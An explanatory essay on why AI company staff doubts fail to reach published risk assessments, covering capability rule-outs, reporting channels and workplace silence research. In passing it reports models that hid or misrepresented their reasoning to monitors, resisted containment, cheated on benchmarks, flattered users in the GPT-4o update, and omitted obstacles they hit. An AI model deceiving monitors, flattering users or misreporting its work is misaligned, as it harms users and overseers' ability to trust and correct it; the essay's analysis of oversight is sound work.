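# Why staff doubts fail to show up in published AI risk assessments

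## What AI risk assessments are, and where staff judgment enters them

An AI risk assessment is a written account of how much serious harm an AI model could do and what its developer has done to prevent it. The developer usually writes the assessment. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them, and AI research that becomes too fast for anyone to supervise. Employees run most of the tests, read the results and draft the text, and executives approve the conclusion.

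A doubt is a participant's belief, voiced or not, that the assessment's conclusion is wrong or less certain than the published wording suggests. It becomes a dissent once the participant raises it with someone involved in the decision. Some doubts appear in the published assessment, some turn out to rest on a misunderstanding, and some are lost before publication.

### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous, how staff test for them and who decides. It does not assess any particular model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Company leaders write the framework.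 Staff read it because they must follow it, and outsiders read it so they can hold the company to it.

AI companies publish the conclusions of their risk assessments in system cards, which accompany new models and report the tests, their results and the safety decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reaches typical conclusions: the model does not cross the thresholds for helping to create novel weapons or for automating research, and Anthropic is releasing it with certain protections in place.

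A risk report is broader. In it, a company argues how much risk its models pose overall, including models it uses only internally if they add enough to the danger. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August report was 186 pages long and described an unreleased model more capable than any the company sold. The public version may be redacted, but under the February framework Anthropic staff with ordinary clearance receive the full text, so they can compare what their colleagues wrote with what the public sees.

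Company staff also write risk reports for regulators. California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "Safety and Security Reports". Officials read these filings to judge whether the company has assessed and limited its risks as required. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information expected under both regimes.

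### Ruling out a capability

Most of the conclusions in these documents depend on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A judgment that a model has not reached the threshold is called a rule-out.

A model would cross the threshold Anthropic called AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Testing this directly would require giving a model the job for several months. Anthropic instead built sets of shorter research tasks, reasoning that any model able to do the whole job should manage most of them, so a model that failed them could not do the job. For one set, the company chose a cut-off score of 0.6, low enough for it to be confident that a model scoring lower had not reached the threshold.

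A low score rules the capability out, but a high score does not show that the model has it, because a real researcher also has to plan for weeks, notice when a plan has failed and work with other people. Once a model clears the cut-off, assessors can learn very little more from the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, reported that the model scored roughly at the pre-defined cut-offs and that staff opinion had "also" informed the rule-out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 followed three months later. On the research tasks with a cut-off of 0.6, Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. On other tasks, the margins were much larger. Opus 4.6 made the training of a small language model run 34 times faster, where the cut-off was 4. With experimental supporting software, it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times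 faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it run 300 times faster.

A few tests still supported the rule-out. In one, the model had to write a compiler, and it passed 65.83% of the harder checks, below the cut-off of 90%. But Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests of AI research ability were saturated, meaning the model's scores were now too high for the tests to provide useful evidence for a rule-out. It kept the rule-out, relying mainly on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described itself as being in a "gray zone".

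In biology, Anthropic also found its automated tests for the higher threshold largely saturated, and relied on expert testers and on trials comparing people working with the model to people working without it. Even the numerical results depended partly on judgment. In one trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier treated fewer than 4.5 failures as the warning sign, but after consulting experts it lowered the figure to 1.8, so participants must now make fewer errors to trigger the warning. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which would not have triggered it under either figure, but someone still had to choose the figure, and a colleague could reasonably have chosen a different one.

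Anthropic's February 2026 framework replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold with one that a model meets if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave two reasons for ruling out that the threshold had been met, neither of them a benchmark score. It saw no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the August risk report, reports that the company's clearest tests no longer register capability gains.

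A rule-out of this kind can depend on a narrow margin. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November post about the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's decision that the model stays below the research threshold. He cited an estimate by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's rule-out narrowly holds at 1.9 but fails at 3. People have to decide which figure to believe and whether a speed-up counts as "sustained".

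It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also run out of useful tests for AI research ability. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares Anthropic's card with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, and that similar practices were common across the industry. These findings concern how companies report results, not whether their tests are still useful.

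Under Anthropic's old framework, crossing a threshold brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy. Test scores offer some protection against it, because anyone can compare them with a cut-off fixed in advance. Staff impressions offer much less protection, so it matters a good deal who makes these judgments and whether a colleague with a different impression is heard.

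### Three doubts that are easy to confuse

The simplest doubt is that the finding is wrong. For example, Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, and Mowshowitz, who is outside the company, thinks it should have judged otherwise.

A different doubt is that the finding is right but less certain than stated. For example, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But METR thought that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and that it would likely have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It based its agreement mostly on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and several months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

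This doubt is easy to miss inside a company. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If her colleagues ask whether she agrees that it has not, she will say yes, and they will count her as agreeing. If the published text then treats the matter as settled, no one will have recorded her serious doubt.

An employee can also accept the finding and its stated certainty but still think the release decision is wrong. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and released the new model. An employee might think "low" is exactly right but that a company should not release a model at that level of risk. Williams and Freund observe that under the February framework, Anthropic could even publish a report that finds the risk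 unacceptably high and still justify going ahead.

These doubts need different remedies. Softer wording or a published probability may fully satisfy an employee who thinks the assessment overstates its certainty. Neither will help one who thinks the model has crossed the line, and no change to the description of the test results will satisfy one who objects to the release.

### Corrections and losses

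Some doubts can drop out of a document without loss, because staff also remove errors, and a good editing process removes many of them. Anthropic lists changes at the front of the Opus 4.6 card, and most are corrections of this kind. For example, better detection of cheating by the model found three more instances on one benchmark, and the reported score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Anthropic first wrote that it would prepare a sabotage risk report for "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5, then changed this to "all future frontier models". The edit brought the text closer to the promise in the Opus 4.5 card, which was already about frontier models, though it looks like a quiet narrowing of that promise.

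As a rough test, an edit to an assessment is a correction if the people who did the work would agree, knowing everything they know, that the new version is more accurate. The edit has filtered out information if readers come away more reassured than the people who ran the tests. For example, removing a tester's objection is a correction if she withdrew it after learning that she had misread the threshold. If she still holds the objection, leaving it out of the final text filters out information.

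In some cases in between, the information is published but has little effect. Simula notes that testing by the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the result in the card, in Simula's words "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. In both cases a careful reader can still find the material, which isn't possible when a doubt never gets into the draft.

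### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders learn of a doubt when somebody leaks it, the company discloses it, or a reviewer with inside access finds it. Companies do sometimes disclose doubts. For example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic released a trial version of a risk report together with a critique by two colleagues and another by METR. More often, a company publishes caveats as its own. The limitations section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Readers cannot tell whether such a caveat began as one employee's dissent.

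METR's review shows that finding an error in a risk report can depend on access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person had clearly been answering a different question, so the employee may not have had any doubts. The published sentence was still inaccurate, and no outside reader could have known. METR expected Anthropic to correct it, and moved the matter to a footnote and an appendix in an updated review. METR (2026) recommends that people read the original.

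METR reviewed the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons. It received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff.

No one can yet say how many staff doubts are left out of published risk assessments. If outsiders know of ten at some company, the staff may have held twelve or two hundred, and the published documents could look the same either way. The ten would also not be a fair sample, because people tend to leak what alarms them most and companies have good reason to disclose the doubts that do them little harm. An accurate count would need a record of each doubt, written before drafting began, and someone outside the company with permission to read it.

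What can be described is the route. On the way from a tester's mind to the published page, a doubt passes through these stages:

1. A tester forms the doubt, and either voices it or keeps quiet.
2. The tester tries to support it with a measurement or a written impression, if a suitable test exists and there is time to run it.
3. Colleagues combine it with other people's views, in a survey or a summary.
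4. The authors of the assessment include it in the draft, soften it or leave it out, and other staff comment.
5. Executives make the decision and approve the text.
6. The company publishes the document, and sends regulators whatever the law requires.
7. An outside reviewer, if there is one, may find what the earlier stages left out.

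## Why staff keep doubts to themselves

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain. Researchers also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

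In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills does not show that either company left these doubts out of a published assessment. Most of the doubts concern unreleased models, which normally have no system card yet. Anthropic's risk reports cover some of these models, but nobody has matched a particular doubt from the article to a passage in those reports.

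These employees were arguing with colleagues about whether to release the models and whether to train more, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Executives at both companies presumably know that many of their staff are worried. It is much less clear whether a tester who doubts a specific finding tells the people writing it up, and she may have several reasons not to.

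### Money and contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares. A former employee who criticized the company could lose a great deal of money. After reporters exposed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from a policy of threatening to claw back stock options from people who didn't cooperate, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI also said it would release past employees from the agreements. According to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit for this but thought staff might still fear being fired and sued for damages.

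In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported on a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment and nondisclosure agreements and severance terms. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the whistleblowers alleged that the company could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that it made them waive their right to whistleblower compensation.

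OpenAI has since replaced most of this. In November 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it no longer used non-disparagement clauses, except where it and an employee had agreed not to disparage each other. It said it still had confidentiality clauses that could affect some public statements, with exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators. The institute published these answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, but leaking confidential information to the media still counts as misconduct.

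In version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic makes a broader promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave the employee free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

The exit agreements are good evidence that OpenAI discouraged criticism from people who had left. They are weaker evidence about how doubts get left out of a risk assessment, because an exit agreement doesn't stop a current tester from objecting in a meeting. Their main effect was probably to limit what outsiders could learn afterwards.

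Current employees may still have a financial reason to keep quiet. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and a dismissed employee could lose large future payouts. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, suggests that this might deter staff from leaking. The same risk might also deter someone from pressing an objection that irritates her manager, but no published evidence measures how often this happens.

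### Keeping a seat at the table

Some people stay quiet in public because they want to keep influencing decisions. The evidence comes from a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on AI risk. Gladstone's researchers spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024) interviewed two of the report's writers for *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*.

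Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of those who shared concerns were weighing whether to go public. They expected to lose their ability to influence key decisions later if they did. They confided in Gladstone instead, and Harris described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who were not convinced that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe.

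Gladstone cited an expert with "direct knowledge" of one AI company's practices who judged that the company was gaming its evaluations. Developers who know the questions in advance can adjust a model until it passes without removing the dangerous ability. Other staff worried that their company could not contain a very capable system or protect its models from theft.

Gladstone withheld the names of the employees and their companies, so outsiders cannot compare their concerns with what those companies published. The figure of 200 also covers all the experts, not just company staff, and Perrigo does not say how many employees held each concern. The interviews show that at least some people had a motive to keep quiet, but not how common that motive is.

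Suppose a tester thinks her company has been slightly too confident about a model that is probably safe. If she objects publicly, she might be excluded from assessing the next model, which could be much more dangerous, so she waits. When the next model arrives, the same reasoning applies. Waiting may be the right choice each time, but if she always waits, readers of the published assessments will never learn that she had doubts.

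Harris was talking about public whistleblowing, which clearly reduces a person's influence. Raising an objection with a colleague reduces it much less. But a tester may feel that she can only hold up a release a few times before people stop listening to her, so she may prefer to save her objections for a model that worries her more.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, about two weeks after the exit agreements became public, thirteen people signed an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. About half of them signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

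According to TechRepublic, a technology news site, the signers wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the company, regulators or independent organisations, support a culture of open criticism, and end retaliation. Axios adds that the signers wanted protection from retaliation for people who publicly share confidential information about risks if other processes have failed.

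They also explained why existing law did not meet their needs. Ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", they wrote, while many of the risks that concerned them were "not yet regulated", in the passage that CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* quotes. This is close to the position of a tester who disagrees with a rule-out. Her employer may have followed every law and every internal procedure, and she may still think the conclusion is too confident. (California has since protected some reports of catastrophic risk by law.)

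*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, observed that the letter's signers called their employers reckless without offering many details. The signers blamed confidentiality agreements, which is plausible, but outsiders still can't check the underlying concerns. Thirteen people who chose to sign are also a poor guide to what the rest of the staff think. Still, current employees had enough at stake that several wouldn't attach their names even to a request for better procedures.

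### What people leave unsaid at work

Employees elsewhere hold back too. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries. They asked each whether they had ever felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them, what the issue was and why they had said nothing. About 85% recalled at least one such occasion.

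Roughly 30% feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which was the most common reason. Slightly fewer worried about damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and a little over a fifth feared punishment, such as losing a promotion or a job.

The 85% is the share of people who had kept quiet at least once, and someone with a long career has had many chances to do so. It does not mean that employees withhold most of their concerns. The sample was also small and did not include AI testers as a group, and the researchers relied on people's memories of their own motives.

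The reasons are more useful than the headline figure. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. An anonymous hotline and a rule against retaliation could reduce that fear a lot, but they won't help much with an employee who doesn't want colleagues to find her tiresome, or who thinks the decision has already been made. A tester who believes executives will release the model whatever she says has little reason to spend an evening writing up her doubt.

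### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Staff can also leave a doubt unmentioned when nobody is afraid or trying to hide anything. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. They had written the profiles so that one candidate was clearly the best to a reader who had all the information.

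Stasser and Titus gave every student in some groups the full profiles of the candidates, and about 83% of these groups chose the best one. In other groups, each student saw the best candidate's weaknesses but only some of the strengths, so a rival looked better. The four students in each group still had all the facts between them and could have found the right answer by sharing what they knew, but only about 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

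In this arrangement, which psychologists call a hidden profile, the correct answer becomes visible only when members combine facts they hold separately. The students could talk freely and had no reason to deceive each other, but their discussions mostly failed to bring out the missing facts.

Part of the explanation is probability, as Stasser and Titus set out in later work. Suppose each member of a group has the same chance *p* of mentioning any fact they know. If *n* members know the fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 30%, in a group of four, a fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. The gap is wider in larger groups. In a group of sixteen, the chance rises to 99.7% for a fact that everyone knows but is still 30% for a fact that only one member knows.

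Preferences make this worse because people arrive with an opinion based on the facts they have and tend to bring up facts that support it. When most of them already agree, they may settle the question before anyone mentions the information that would have changed their minds. A fact that several people recognise also sounds more reliable than one that a single member reports and nobody else can confirm.

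Later experiments have mostly agreed with the original. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that only one member had, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that discussed more of the unshared information made better decisions. Talking through computers rather than in person made no difference, so moving a discussion to a chat channel is unlikely to solve the problem.

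An AI risk assessment has many of the same features. Suppose the whole team has seen benchmark scores just below the cut-off, but only one tester has read the transcripts in which the model noticed that its plan had failed and made a better one. In a meeting about the rule-out, everyone can discuss the scores. The transcripts will come up only if she raises them, and her colleagues will then have to trust her account or read them themselves.

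The comparison is limited because most of these experiments gave strangers a short task with a known correct answer, whereas assessors are specialists who know each other's jobs and can work on a question for weeks. A team that knows who read the transcripts can ask that person about them. The experiments do suggest that someone has to ask, because a general invitation to raise concerns does not change the odds that a doubt comes up.

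### Anthropic's reporting channel

AI companies have formal channels for staff who do want to raise a concern. At Anthropic, an employee who suspects that the company has broken its safety framework can file a report under her own name or anonymously. She can choose from recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

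Anthropic then promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and document both the report and its findings. Every quarter, the board gets an update on these reports, including those Anthropic could not confirm. If a confirmed report involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may notify the public.

This is an improvement on the earlier arrangement. In December 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, described the version Anthropic had just published. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer went to the company's president (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). The 2026 version also has a route for informal inquiries, which should make it easier to ask a question without accusing anyone of a breach.

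The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly approve each risk report, so a tester who thinks a report is overconfident and takes the most obvious route will be complaining to one of the two people who approved it. She can go to another executive instead, but that executive would have to question a colleague's judgment on a technical matter that the colleague probably knows better.

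### OpenAI's reporting channel

OpenAI separates misconduct from what it calls "AI Safety Concerns". Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described the duty to speak up in terms of misconduct, but the January 2026 version covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. Its examples include failure to follow OpenAI's safety framework (the Preparedness Framework), gaps in testing, and new risks from a model's capabilities.

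OpenAI reasonably asks staff to start with ordinary discussion, because these questions often need a lot of context. Employees who are uncomfortable with that, or think the matter needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them.

Compliance reviews the concern with experts in the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may decide that the people responsible have made the decision, or are making it, with the appropriate colleagues involved. Otherwise they may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation.

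OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The procedure for AI safety concerns has no such deadlines. Compliance promises to tell the employee when the review is over, which may be after the model's release.

OpenAI also warns staff that they won't always get their way, and that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong" if a decision was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. That is true, and a company that reopened a decision whenever somebody disagreed would struggle to finish an assessment. But an employee who is unsure whether her doubt is worth raising could easily take the warning as a reason to drop it.

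*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI still found no appeals process for employees who disagree with an outcome and no commitment to report how often staff use the system. It was also unsure how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives.

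### Whether the channels fit this kind of doubt

A tester who thinks a permitted judgment is overconfident could use some of these channels, even though no rule has been broken. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that their policies cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed only violations of laws and regulations. All four said they protect people who report in good faith, without requiring them to be certain.

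The institute also asked about misleading communications to outsiders about AI capabilities, and about gaps between a company's public claims and its internal practices. This category is the closest to an overconfident risk assessment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they covered it, but OpenAI did not select it. OpenAI's 2026 policy does not list it among the examples either, although a tester could probably present her doubt as a concern about the model itself.

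At Anthropic, a tester might even be able to call an overconfident report a breach of the framework, in which the company states that it intends its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". Her complaint would be strong if she knew the writers had deliberately omitted a worrying result, but much weaker if they had seen the same results and sincerely reached a more optimistic conclusion.

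So a tester can usually report her doubt through some channel. An investigator can then establish whether someone skipped a required test, but there is often no such fact to establish when one expert puts the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 5% and another puts it at 30%. At OpenAI, the reviewers can close the case after confirming that the right people knew about the disagreement. That helps a tester whose objection never reached the decision makers, but not one whose objection they heard and rejected. Neither company's policy requires the published assessment to mention that she disagreed.

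Staff who raise this kind of doubt also find it harder to stay anonymous. Anyone in a company might have noticed a late report, but perhaps only three people have read a particular set of transcripts. To make her case, the tester has to describe what she saw, and that description may identify her even if the software does not.

### How much staff use the channels

Very little is public about why staff keep doubts to themselves. The best evidence comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or its protections against them.

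An empty inbox could mean that staff had no serious concerns, or that they raised their concerns in ordinary conversation. It could also mean that they didn't trust the channel or didn't think their doubts counted as noncompliance. METR tried to check some of Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

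METR uncovered a problem by asking a direct question. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had noticed the error and kept quiet, but the absence of noncompliance reports did not mean that the draft was sound.

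AIWI has urged companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often the people who file them suffer retaliation. It is also surveying staff at six AI companies about the barriers to speaking up, and plans to publish the results. For now, much of its evidence comes from other industries. It reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021 involved people who had first gone to their employer, as did 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

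Those figures are a weaker argument against reporting internally than they seem, because some of the difference is unavoidable. An employer can hardly retaliate against someone whose report it doesn't know about, so people who went only to the regulator will rarely appear among the retaliation cases. The figures also concern reports of suspected securities law violations, which are usually more serious than telling a colleague that a rule-out looks too confident.

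AIWI has also examined six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. But because these cases all became public, they leave out employees whose managers listened and corrected the draft, as well as those who raised a doubt once, got no answer and let it go.

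## Testers' impressions and unfinished tests

A tester can tell her colleagues about a doubt and still not get it into the assessment, because she has no result for them to include. She may have no way to measure what bothers her, or she may run out of time to finish a suitable test.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three things that companies rarely publish together: what the testers had said, what the other evidence showed and how the company decided.

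To check its updates, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch and mostly concerned malicious users seeking help to do harm. Experienced staff talked to each new model to see how it behaved, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it.

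Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or flattery of users, for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

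The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched it and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. A flattering model would therefore do well on the test. Users did like the model, but the testers were right that something was wrong with it.

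OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for big launches, and it had expected this update to be subtle, so there was probably no document where the testers' doubt could have appeared. OpenAI admitted that even its release notes had said too little.

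The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, proposed an early trial for volunteers, and said it would publish known limitations with its smaller updates.

### How much an impression is worth

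On the day OpenAI published its account, the developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks (Willison 2025). This is easier to see in hindsight, and the AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It noted that models often feel odd during development, and that testers can struggle to identify what is wrong or talk themselves into either view. OpenAI also had perhaps hundreds of other signals to check, and the newsletter acknowledged that "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!"

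A hypothetical example shows why both reactions are reasonable. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious flaw that the formal tests miss. Testers feel that something is off with 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones, so they flag 40 flawed updates and 285 sound ones. A flagged update then has a 12% chance of being flawed, up from 5% before the testers tried it. Their unease is evidence of a flaw, but about seven out of eight flagged updates are sound, so a company that cancelled every flagged update would mostly be cancelling sound ones.

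A 12% chance of a serious flaw is still high enough to justify another week of testing if the delay would do little harm. Without cancelling the launch, OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations bothered them, had them score those conversations on a fixed scale, or written a test based on them. It had done something similar in 2024, when it built several new quantitative evaluations in response to reports from outside testers of GPT-4o.

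Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the invented numbers with real ones. The company published this episode because the testers turned out to be right, and companies have little reason to write about models that felt odd to testers but caused no trouble.

Another good argument for counting only measured results is that it protects against both alarm and complacency. Neither an employee frightened by one transcript nor an executive who wants to launch can change a model's risk rating on impression alone. In OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o, this rule led to a rating that went against the company's interest. OpenAI compared political articles and chatbots produced by the model with articles by professional writers. The model was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and under thresholds fixed in advance OpenAI rated its written persuasion as medium risk. Someone judging by overall impression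 could easily have rated it low, because the model was no more persuasive than the writers overall.

The rule fails when nobody has built a test for the problem, because an unmeasured flaw is then treated as if it did not exist. This is roughly what happened in April 2025.

### Impressions that reach the system card

OpenAI had published impressions before. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reported "anecdotal evidence" that echoes, background noise and poor audio weakened the model's safety behaviour. It also reported a worry among red teamers, the people OpenAI had asked to probe the model for faults, that false information and conspiracy theories might be more persuasive in a spoken voice, especially an emotional one.

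Alongside this worry, OpenAI reported a study that found the voice version posed a low risk of persuasion. Audio clips from the model shifted people's opinions 78% as much as clips from humans, and conversations with the model 65% as much as conversations with humans. Because OpenAI published both the worry and the study, a careful reader can see that the study, which measured hypothetical party preferences, doesn't quite address the red teamers' worry about conspiracy theories.

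The card also described early users who seemed to be forming a bond with the model. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI called for continued investigation. More than eight months later, it shipped the flattering update without having made its work on emotional reliance part of the launch process or turned the published concern into a launch test.

OpenAI now tests much more of this behaviour. Its cards also cover smaller updates. One of these, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on deceptive interactions with users and on cases that users had flagged. The "Blocker Deception" section of November's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers a model's failure to mention obstacles it ran into. Both new models did this more than their predecessor, according to the highlights discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A few years ago, the launch team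 might have heard about this only through a tester's remark that the model seemed evasive.

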